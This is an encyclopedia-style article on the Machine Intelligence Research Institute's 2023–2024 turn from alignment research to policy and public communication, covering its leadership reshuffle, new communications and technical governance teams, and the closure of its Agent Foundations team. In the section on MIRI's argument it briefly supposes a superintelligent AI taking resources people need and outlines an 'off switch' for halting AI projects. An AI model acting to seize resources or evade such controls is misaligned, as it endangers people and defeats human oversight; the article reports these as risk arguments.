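# MIRI's leadership and organisational restructuring, 2023–2024

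## MIRI before 2023 and why it changed direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose stated purpose is to help prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). For most of its history it pursued this through alignment research, technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2023 and 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, appointed a new chief executive and reorganised its staff to fit the new priorities. Most of the evidence about why it made these changes comes from MIRI's own people.

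### Changes of purpose, 2000–2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the reverse of MIRI's present aim, because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, gives this account in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the post in which he set out the new strategy (from here on, the January 2024 strategy update). He writes that Yudkowsky looked into the assumption, decided it was completely wrong, and turned the institute towards alignment around 2003.

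The turn was probably less sharp than that, and for a while the institute seems to have both wanted to build AI quickly and worried about its dangers. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute's early tax forms already listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was the early word for what researchers now call aligned, and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

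From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI, from which the forum LessWrong grew. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) reported that the institute had spun off its rationality training, passed the Summit to Singularity University and taken its present name. It would now do research, chiefly mathematics, and put less effort into public outreach. MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige it could not match. Mathematical results also attracted readers more easily than essays on strategy did. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

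MIRI came to call its mathematical work Agent Foundations. This work concerns how reasoning, goal-directed systems function, particularly those that are part of the world they reason about. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) that such a system has no crisp boundary with its surroundings, is smaller than they are, must reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against one another. A chess program avoids these problems because it reasons only about a small board that it is not part of. One result, logical induction, showed how a reasoner could in principle assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Soares did not expect engineers to use it. He valued it because he and his colleagues could not have written down any such theory a few years earlier, and he called this kind of progress "deconfusion".

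### The 2017 programme and the people in charge

Soares had led MIRI as Executive Director since June 2015 and also sat on its board. His deputy, Bourgon, had joined in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering, according to his MIRI staff biography, *Malo Bourgon*. Bourgon became chief operating officer in March 2016. In its notice of the appointment, MIRI called him "second-in-command" and put him in charge of the operations staff, events, finances and internal systems. Yudkowsky was a Senior Research Fellow and a board member. Edwin Evans chaired the board until the reshuffle that MIRI announced in October 2023.

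By 2017, according to the history on MIRI's website, its leaders had grown more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They began a second, engineering-heavy line of research alongside Agent Foundations, and it became their main focus. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's AI systems by repeatedly making small adjustments to a network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Gradient descent produces systems that work but that their developers cannot easily understand. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but produced systems open to inspection from the start. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and began hiring engineers, having previously looked only for an unusual kind of mathematician.

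MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Under a policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", it kept results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. He feared that an insight into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they worked in private. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because it would make recruiting harder and give donors less work to judge.

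In the same post, Soares ruled out the work MIRI does now. He wrote that by alignment research "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". MIRI was not trying to make the wider field take the danger more seriously, or to persuade anyone of anything. He granted that well-aimed outreach could be very valuable, but said that most people who worried about advanced AI were already doing some form of it. He thought MIRI's comparative advantage was in working on the core problems.

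### "Largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the new programme expected it to end soon, but two years later he stopped treating it as MIRI's main effort. In a statement included in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a December post by Bourgon, he said the project "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep giving it most of their attention. He did not know whether they had executed it badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the problem, because Soares saw alignment as work with a deadline and thought research that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded.

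This admission covered only the 2017 programme, not Agent Foundations, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind the failed work. Outsiders can do little to check the admission. Soares defined failure by the leaders' loss of hope, and because MIRI had kept the research private, nobody else could tell which of his explanations was right. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete progress than expected.

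Some of the staff on the programme left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments. Bourgon wrote that MIRI could next house a wider mix of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry the old theories forward in another form. Every option was a kind of research. He didn't mention governments or the general public, and nothing in the post suggests that MIRI's leaders were considering the course they took three years later.

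The search continued through 2021 and 2022, supported by large donations. MIRI kept both Agent Foundations and the 2017 programme going on a smaller scale. It also tried new projects, including a late 2021 offer of $200,000 for a set of stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, on the theory that a language model trained on such material would be easier to understand. In July 2021 it dropped a plan to leave the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because it was unsure of its long-term direction.

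MIRI's leaders spent much of their time explaining how bad they thought things were. MIRI published a series of conversations with other researchers in late 2021, and in June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) Some months earlier, he had written that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. These pieces were still written for people in the field, but they meant that MIRI already had its case in writing when a larger audience arrived.

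### Why the argument points away from research

Bourgon gave a short version of that case in his *Written statement* (2023) to the US Senate. He argued that developers will probably soon be able to build AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and that progress will not stop at the human level, just as it did not in chess. Developers grow current systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody really understands how they work or knows how to make a much more capable system want what people want. Such a system could be deadly without being hostile, just as humans have wiped out many species without ill will because human goals conflicted with what those species needed. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) contains an earlier form of the argument: nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, which gives a superintelligent system a reason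 to take the ones people are using.

These views are compatible with doing alignment research, as MIRI had done for years. The argument against relying on research is that it may be too slow. Bourgon thought alignment was solvable in principle, but through an effort that might take generations. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away. (The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher said 52.) If both estimates are roughly right, no plausible improvement in alignment research would make it fast enough, and the remaining option is to delay AGI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that smarter-than-human AI, if it comes this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe".

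Both guesses are open to dispute, and readers of the January 2024 strategy update immediately disputed one of them. One commenter estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that their failure was weak evidence about what others might do. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein discarded it in a single year. On this view, a field can look hopeless until shortly before someone solves its problem, and the sensible response to MIRI's failure is to fund more people who think differently from MIRI. That seems a fair point about the strength of the evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the breakthrough within nine years.

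### What changed in 2023

Bourgon acknowledged that MIRI had long thought an enforced international halt so difficult that it placed more hope in alignment, despite the lack of progress there. This changed because MIRI became both less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading the public.

The release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, contributed to both. They were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that dangerous systems might need few further discoveries. They also got the public talking about AI. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by international agreement. By Bourgon's account, the article was the magazine's most visited page for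 a week, and people with no background in the subject responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, then made public statements that Bourgon thought were pivotal. Hundreds of researchers and public figures, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

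His last example is the Senate's AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, introduced it as a session on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). He asked the participants for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. According to a press report on MIRI's media page, there were seventeen participants, and each had thirty seconds or less. Bourgon, one of the participants, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

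The forum cannot have caused the change of strategy, since MIRI had announced its shift of focus two months earlier. It is better read as a sign that the bet was not absurd. All these episodes show only that the risk was getting attention. Senators took notes on the probability of doom without agreeing to halt anything, and signing a one-sentence statement about extinction did not commit anyone to a moratorium. Bourgon acknowledged that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but wrote that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

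### The three objectives

The January 2024 strategy update lists MIRI's new objectives in this order:

- **Policy:** raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, until people understand it far better and can keep it out of malicious or careless hands.
- **Communications:** explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience.
- **Research:** continue a range of projects, some on alignment and some in support of the other two objectives.

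Communications was mainly meant to support policy. Bourgon wrote that both would "likely" rank above research, and Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, noted her disagreement in a footnote. He thought that if governments would not agree to a halt, the next best thing was an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

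An off switch raises questions outside both alignment research and ordinary politics, such as how one country would know that another had really stopped. Verification of this kind is a central example of technical governance, which is research on the technical side of AI rules and treaties. Bourgon had already asked the Senate for a registry of advanced AI chips and for research into how to tell whether a computer cluster is being used to develop AI. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work in a fundraising post as finding out how to halt the development of superintelligence, from broad plans to fine details, and taking the results to policymakers.

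MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so the law limits how much of its activity can be lobbying. Bourgon wrote that this somewhat limited MIRI's policy work, and that MIRI cooperated closely with groups that were legally freer to campaign.

A second commenter on the update worried instead that if MIRI staked its public case on alignment being very hard, and the next few years brought progress, or something most people could not tell from progress, MIRI might lose the credibility to warn about anything else. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that its case did not rest on that claim alone, but that the claim was true and belonged in the argument. They added that without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time, they would be much less keen on government intervention.

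## Who took which leadership role

MIRI changed its chief executive before it announced its new strategy. Bourgon took over from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023, and MIRI made the change official in June. The public learned of it only in October, when Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, wrote that MIRI was "somewhat overdue" in sharing the news. The trial began a month before Yudkowsky's *TIME* article appeared, so the article and the public's response cannot have prompted the trial, though they may have made it easier to confirm Bourgon.

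### The five posts

The announcement introduced two new managers, Duleba and Lisa Thiergart, and gave leadership posts to five people who were already at MIRI. Of those five appointments, it dated only Bourgon's. MIRI described the five leaders' responsibilities as follows:

| Person | Before | After | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | Chief operating officer | Chief executive officer (CEO) | Leads MIRI, with "a lot more decision-making authority" than before |
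| Nate Soares | Executive Director and board member | President and board member | Plays a central part in guiding MIRI and setting its vision and strategy |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Senior Research Fellow and board member | Chair of the board | No new duties described |
| Alex Vermeer | Operations staff | Chief operating officer | Runs the operations team and helps Bourgon find and remove MIRI's main constraints |
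| Jimmy Rintjema | Business operations staff | Chief financial officer | Runs business operations, including finance and human resources |

Soares had headed the organisation and set much of its direction. Bourgon now headed it and had more say in its direction than before, but Soares kept a large role in strategy. MIRI did not say whose view would prevail if the two disagreed.

Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as chair, and Evans stayed on the board. MIRI said the title better reflected "the de facto reality" that Yudkowsky's views already carried a lot of weight in its strategy. Vermeer and Rintjema also received titles for work they had largely been doing. Vermeer had run the operations team for some time. He joined MIRI in 2012, and according to MIRI's late-2024 staff page, *Our Team*, his work included workshops, technical publications and recruiting researchers. Rintjema arrived in 2015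 and gradually took over more of the finances and personnel work.

### A chief executive outside the board

Bourgon became CEO rather than Executive Director, a common title for the chief executive of an American nonprofit. MIRI uses the word "director" in a title only for members of its board of directors, the body legally responsible for the charity. Unlike Soares, Bourgon was not on the board.

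MIRI presented this as a point about clear titles, but it also concerns power. A nonprofit's chief executive answers to its board, and MIRI's board includes Bourgon's predecessor and the institute's founder, who both also work at MIRI. Two of Bourgon's most senior colleagues therefore help to oversee him.

This is an inference from the structure, and it shows who could overrule Bourgon, not that anyone has. Soares and Yudkowsky do not have a majority, as they are two of the five directors listed in MIRI's *Team*, a staff page from spring 2026. The others are Evans, Blake Borgeson and Anna Salamon. If Bourgon wanted to take MIRI in a direction that Soares and Yudkowsky both opposed, he would need the votes of all three to win a full board vote.

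### Three research budgets

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising. The board gave each of them a budget for technical research instead of leaving the choice to the new chief executive, so any of them could fund a project without persuading the other two. MIRI also funded research as an organisation.

There was a good case for letting three people choose research separately. The 2017 programme had failed, and by Bourgon's account Soares and Yudkowsky had since found no new approach that gave them much hope, so three people might find something that a single agreed programme would miss. But the arrangement also limited Bourgon's new authority, because two of his colleagues received research money from the board.

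MIRI gave no amounts and said only that the board was "currently" doing this. In its late 2025 fundraising post, MIRI still reported a small amount of in-house alignment research but did not mention separate budgets, which may have lapsed by then.

### Reasons for the handover

Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". He wrote that Bourgon had run MIRI well from day to day for many years. He gave the example of a rural residence that Bourgon acquired during the pandemic for staff who wanted to avoid cities, and got running smoothly. Soares had concentrated on research and high-level strategy.

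He also cited low morale in recent years and said he had not seen many hopeful paths ahead. Growing public awareness of AI had opened some social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

A reader of the announcement asked whether these reasons conflicted, and why low morale was an argument for keeping the status quo. The question was fair, since giving old arrangements new titles would presumably do little for morale.

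Bourgon replied that the low morale had several sources. Most people at MIRI had grown more pessimistic over the previous few years, and Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they favoured. Bourgon also thought it had been rough on the organisation to have both its chief executive and its founder show their despair openly.

Bourgon explained that the "status quo" referred to duties. Over about seven years as chief operating officer, he had taken on more and more of the work that a chief executive would do elsewhere. But Soares had still been in charge, so he had had a significant effect on MIRI's culture. Bourgon thought he was better than Soares at some parts of managing and leading people, and hoped to "rally the troops" in a way Soares had been less able to.

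This reply mostly answers the objection, but it implies that the handover was a bigger change than Soares's phrase suggests. Bourgon's daily work may have stayed much the same, but he became responsible for the culture and meant to handle it differently. It is harder to say whether he succeeded. He was describing his own strengths at the start of the job, and he did not claim that the outlook for AI had improved.

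The comments under the announcement then turned to despair. One commenter doubted that showing despair helps any organisation and asked why MIRI would be an exception. Bourgon had not defended it as a management technique, and someone else pointed out that the two men were showing what they really believed. Another commenter thought the bluntness came after a long period in which more optimistic people kept failing to take in the arguments.

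### How Soares had managed a research team

In the same month, some of the researchers Soares had mentored discussed the experience publicly. In the LessWrong dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa and his teammates, including Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, answered questions about their work. Kwa had joined MIRI in September 2022, on a team that eventually had six members. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may extend to new situations further than its alignment does, and later studied broader questions about how an idealised goal-directed mind would think.

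Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have given them much better feedback, but Soares had said this would be more taxing for him. The team often took up a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it within days or months. Kwa was disappointed with the output and went part-time in March 2023, having concluded that the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on.

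Soares still worried that such ideas could speed up AI development, so he withheld most of his detailed thinking from the team, and members needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Since they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they could not easily separate his ideas from their own. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. He also found Soares difficult to disagree with. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, so Kwa believed the team had learned to voice fewer objections.

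Kwa partly blamed the team's inexperience and said he felt little resentment. He also didn't think the team should have expected to do better without Soares, because the whole project was a bet on Soares's approach.

Gillen, who joined in May 2023, disagreed with much of this. He had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable, and he found the complaint about concrete problems odd because turning vague confusions into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were trying to learn. He still judged the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and guessed that communication problems had roughly halved its speed.

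Barnett placed himself between the two. He thought the team had often lost months on work Soares did not consider promising, and had understood what Soares wanted only around June 2023, when it was too late. But he also felt much better at thinking about alignment than he had a year earlier. Another teammate credited Soares's mentoring for a line of work they were still pursuing.

The group wrote all this without Soares, then asked for his response and introduced it as important context. In it, he again brought up his limited availability, which he had mentioned to the team at the outset. Readers disagreed about what had gone wrong. One mostly blamed poor management and thought it misguided to focus on either Soares or the people complaining. Another denied that Soares communicated badly but thought he was wrong about important things, and worried that if everyone blamed his manner, MIRI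 would replace him with someone who kept the same policies, including the secrecy.

Bourgon's trial began eight months before this discussion, so the discussion did not cause MIRI to replace Soares. It gives some support to Bourgon's view that Soares was not at his best managing people, and it comes from staff who had no obvious interest in promoting Bourgon. But it concerns one small team doing unusually difficult work, whose members disagreed. It also shows that Soares's new title changed this part of his job very little. Gillen especially valued his guidance in the few months before the discussion, much of which must have come after Bourgon officially took over in June.

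Barnett ended his account by wondering whether the technical work was too hard and whether he should turn to communications and politics instead. By 2026 he was a technical governance researcher at MIRI.

### The same people in 2026

None of the five has left. In spring 2026 MIRI still listed Bourgon as CEO, Soares as president, Vermeer as chief operating officer and Rintjema as chief financial officer. The October *Fortune* article *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) also gives Soares's title as president.

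Yudkowsky remains on the board, but MIRI's public listings do not show whether he still chairs it. The staff page does not identify a chair, and MIRI's August 2026 biography of him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls him only "Co-Founder". This is weak evidence of a change, because MIRI already used that title for him in late 2024.

Soares and Yudkowsky's daily work has changed more than their titles. Soares was the main author of most of MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda, and in 2018 he had insisted that MIRI was not doing outreach. Yudkowsky turned to outreach first. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) credits him with starting its new public campaign through the *TIME* article (which led to questions at a White House press briefing) and a later TED Talk. Both men then appeared on a number of podcasts.

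Yudkowsky and Soares's largest joint project was a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. By the end of that year, MIRI counted them both among the roughly seven full-time members of its communications team. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back on the book's first year and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January.

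Soares seems to have become at least as prominent a speaker as Yudkowsky. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's June newsletter, includes among the previous quarter's media highlights Soares's debate hosted by Neil deGrasse Tyson, his talk at Harvard, his appearance at a CNBC summit for chief executives and two long interviews with him. It also lists an event at Yale and a Fox News segment with Bourgon. Yudkowsky is not in the list, although one quarter's highlights are a poor measure of anyone's workload.

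In October 2023 Duleba said that Bourgon and Yudkowsky each spent some of their time on policy. In another reply, MIRI said it was "much less clear" that direct talks with policymakers should become an important focus, because such talks were far outside its expertise. But two years later Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers were holding most of MIRI's meetings with policymakers and national security professionals. Bourgon also testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

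By August 2026 Bourgon sat on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee* with two retired generals and several scholars of nuclear policy and AI governance. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) This role is very different from running internal systems, as he once did, and is probably close to what Soares had in mind when he said that Bourgon could make better use of the new political opportunities.

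Like Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky also speak for MIRI. When MIRI published a policy statement by the researcher Aaron Scher in late 2026, all three endorsed it "on behalf of MIRI".

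## Teams that were built and a team that was closed

At the start of 2024, public communication was one of MIRI's two top priorities, and its communications team had two members. Rob Bensinger had done most of the work alone since 2014. Gretta Duleba, a former manager of software teams at Google, had gone full-time in September 2023 to build a larger team. MIRI had no governance team yet and still employed a group of Agent Foundations researchers whose work its leaders no longer expected to produce useful results in time.

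### The communications team

Duleba hired three people in early 2024. Harlan Stewart, a former maths and programming instructor, started in February as a generalist. Joe Rogero, previously a reliability engineer, and Mitchell Howe, who had a background in education, joined as writers in late April. Stewart revived MIRI's newsletter, which had not appeared since July 2022. *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* (Howe, 2025), written from inside the team, is the fullest account of the year.

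In MIRI's communications strategy, published in May 2024, Duleba wrote that staffing was the team's main constraint. She wanted more writers (one of whom might become managing editor), another generalist to run projects, and a specialist in social media and multimedia. She also wanted spokespeople other than Yudkowsky. MIRI was already short of his time and energy, and Duleba said it was not trying to increase his fame, "quite the opposite". MIRI might invest heavily in another public face if it found the right person.

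Duleba's plan divided the team's output into "rock" and "wave". Rock content, such as a website or a book, should stay useful for years, while wave content, such as interviews and social media posts, follows the news. Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look up its website, and then subscribe to the newsletter. She wanted to begin with rock content because its benefits last longest. One drawback was that the team could work hard for a year and have little to show outsiders.

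Candidates were scarce because Duleba wanted excellent communicators who would use only valid arguments and who shared MIRI's view of AI. People with one or two of these qualities were much easier to find. She required all three for the first key hires but hoped to relax the last requirement later, because she thought it easier to explain the danger to a good writer than to teach someone who already saw it to write well. MIRI's bluntness probably narrowed the field further. Duleba had rejected advice to be more diplomatic, and she wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but watered down their message in public. Those people presumably included some of the most experienced candidates.

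When a reader asked for deadlines, Duleba declined to give any but described what failure would look like at the end of 2024. MIRI would still depend on a few specific people and still be turning down good press requests. It would have produced nothing, the book would be stuck, and the new website would be worse than the old one or get no visitors.

By that standard, the year was mixed. The website missed its planned 2024 launch dates and launched quietly in early 2025. Howe said some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. Press demand had fallen, which eased the backlog, but MIRI had not solved the underlying problem. It still found spokespeople especially hard to recruit, though work on the book was moving forward.

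Howe attributed some of the website's delay to difficulties with web developers and changes of strategy, but said the biggest problem was the writing. The team had to explain upsetting and sometimes technical ideas to readers less technical than MIRI's usual audience. It made many false starts trying to be approachable while staying as precise and direct as MIRI liked to be.

The staff also disagreed about their readers. MIRI's senior staff knew the many ways clever people close to the field misunderstand its arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences. Each side often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything. A staff retreat in August settled some of the differences. To settle others, Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly,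 and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

This explanation is believable, partly because it does not flatter MIRI. It also shows a limit of Duleba's hiring criteria. She had selected people who agreed with MIRI about AI, and by Howe's account they did, but that did not ensure agreement about how to persuade others.

In late 2024 Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, supporting him through the writing and launch of the book. Duncan Sabien, already at MIRI, took over some of her duties. Duleba left MIRI in early 2026, amicably by her account, and turned to technical alignment research.

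Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would instead publish on time even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording. In practice, it organised the year around the book. MIRI counted roughly seven people on the team in December 2025. Without Soares and Yudkowsky, the team was about the same size as in May 2024, when Duleba wrote that she needed more people.

That month MIRI advertised for two to eight new communications staff, to be in place within three months. The openings included a staff writer, a managing editor and a social media manager, all roles Duleba had wanted or considered nineteen months earlier. Most salaries would be between $80,000 and $160,000, but MIRI also invited any national media figure who would merit a salary of $500,000 to get in touch.

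This time the team grew. In spring 2026 MIRI listed ten people in communications jobs, not counting its leaders. Bensinger, Stewart, Rogero and Howe were still there, and the other six had arrived since the 2024 recap. The list may be incomplete, because it omits Sabien, who co-wrote MIRI's look back at the book's first year.

With more people, MIRI could produce much more wave content. In June 2026 MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a channel with news and commentary seven days a week. Its writers cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that people who come for the other subjects will be more willing to consider MIRI's long-term warnings.

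### Why MIRI built no policy division

MIRI made policy its first objective in 2023 but did not create a department for it. When MIRI announced its new leadership that October, a reader suggested that not creating one might have been a mistake. Duleba disagreed, pointing to the limit on MIRI's policy work as a 501(c)(3) charity, which also covers salaried staff time. MIRI preferred to give technical advice to allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy, and it had little experience dealing with policymakers.

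The reader replied that the tax status was not much of an obstacle. It is fairly easy to set up a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby much more freely, and many charities have one as a sister organisation. MIRI could have started one as its policy arm. The reader added that this mattered only if the law was what held MIRI back.

The reader seems to have been right about the law, which leaves MIRI's inexperience and the existence of better-placed allies as the main reasons. Both were respectable reasons for an organisation that had only just begun to hire communications staff. But MIRI did have research experience, and four months later it founded a team to do research of the kind needed to verify a treaty, which is not lobbying.

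### The Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as research manager in summer 2023, founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024. Peter Barnett, whom Soares had mentored, was the first to join her. In April Stewart wrote that the team hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year. It would look for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more capable. It would also study alternative safety standards and answer governments' requests for comment.

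The team grew slowly. In May MIRI (2024) announced that the podcast host Daniel Filan would soon start part-time as a technical writer. Aaron Scher arrived in July, and MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduced Scher and Joe Collman as new researchers. In February 2025 MIRI (2025) announced that David Abecassis, a video game designer, had joined after spending the previous six months working with the team through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

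The team therefore ended 2024 with four researchers, or five if Abecassis had already started, and perhaps a part-time writer. It reached the bottom of its target range only on a generous count. In spring 2026 MIRI again listed four technical governance researchers: Abecassis, Barnett, Scher and Naci Cankaya. Collman was no longer listed. MIRI also listed a data scientist and several general researchers, some of whom may work with the team.

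The team has produced a lot for its size. In their first year, Barnett and Thiergart argued that testing AI models cannot by itself ensure that the models will not cause a catastrophe. They proposed that companies relying on such tests should have to identify and justify the assumptions behind them. Scher and Thiergart wrote about ways to check whether countries comply with an AI treaty. In 2025 the team helped draft a sample treaty and compared four broad ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It concluded that a global halt was the only one without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. In June 2026 MIRI announced six more papers by the team, to be presented at a workshop of a major machine learning conference.

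It is less clear who leads the team now. By early 2025 Thiergart was moving away from management towards her own work on AI security. She left MIRI after two years, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, her staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology, where she now directs a task force. The task force wants American AI labs to be able to adopt a very high level of security within one to three months of deciding to. MIRI's governance team page calls her "Former Research Lead", and neither that page nor the spring 2026 staff list names a successor.

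MIRI's job advertisements suggest that it has had trouble replacing her. In *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, an advertisement from about autumn 2025, MIRI wrote that it mainly wanted researchers but was "also interested" in a manager. By mid-2026 it was still advertising for a manager and had dropped that remark. It listed the duties roughly in order of need, starting with project management: keeping work on schedule, helping researchers who are stuck, and judging which projects should continue. Relations with policymakers and AI companies had moved from the top of the list to near the bottom. MIRI seems to think the researchers need a permanent head, although they evidently manage without one.

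In August 2026 MIRI also advertised for a policy adviser to help put the team's research into practice. The role is close to the work MIRI decided in 2023 to leave mostly to its allies.

### Thiergart's dissent

Thiergart founded the team a month after publicly disagreeing with the strategy behind it, in a footnote MIRI included in its January 2024 strategy update. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more researchers to do experiments.

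She wanted MIRI's research to shift towards work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and thought MIRI could draw on its experience in Agent Foundations to provide the theory. She thought the debate most lacked strong technical arguments addressed to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, and needed these more than philosophical arguments addressed to the public. She also expected more to come from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

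MIRI's Technical Governance Team did much of the work she described, and its early papers on testing addressed the standards questions she considered urgent. But MIRI still put its public campaign ahead of research, and within six months it closed the Agent Foundations team, whose experience she had hoped to use. She now develops security standards and prototypes with industry and government, which is closer to her footnote than to MIRI's strategy.

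### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI had begun closing research projects before that. In May 2024 it ended the Visible Thoughts Project, its 2021 attempt to buy a collection of annotated stories. MIRI had offered more than $1 million, partly to attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the collection with little supervision. Nobody did, and machine learning had advanced since the project began. MIRI said a dataset it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later.

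The Agent Foundations team was a much larger loss, since it had carried on the research for which MIRI was best known. MIRI had not tried to expand the team in 2021 and 2022. Its June 2024 newsletter announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would be "parting ways" with MIRI at the end of the month and its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time and had moved on to other priorities.

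MIRI said its senior leaders had considered alternatives, including giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under that sponsorship, MIRI would provide the legal home and hold money donated specifically for the group. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group where Stewart had once worked. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but MIRI did not explain what was wrong with the other options.

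Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and looking for work had taken up more.

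The two accounts differ mainly in tone. MIRI's statement makes clear that its leaders made the decision, although "parting ways" suggests a mutual one. By September, MIRI was calling the programme "recently discontinued". Demski's complaint about the lost time supports MIRI's claim that it looked for alternatives, since a quick dismissal would not have taken up months of his time.

Demski planned to continue with much the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main question was when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. But he wanted to work more openly. Years of secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he was unclear about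 what that would be.

Some outsiders thought the team would do better elsewhere. One newsletter reader had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed their mind after talking to the researchers. The reader thought it would be healthier for the team to raise its own money and set its own agenda than to stay in an organisation with little hope for the team's work. Someone else pointed out that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might still support the mathematics. These were good arguments for independence, but the researchers still needed funding for their salaries in July 2024.

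### What a pause would be for

Another reader raised the harder objection that a pause in AI development helps only if someone uses the extra time to solve the remaining problems. The reader asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause, would not at least sponsor research that it thought humanity would eventually need.

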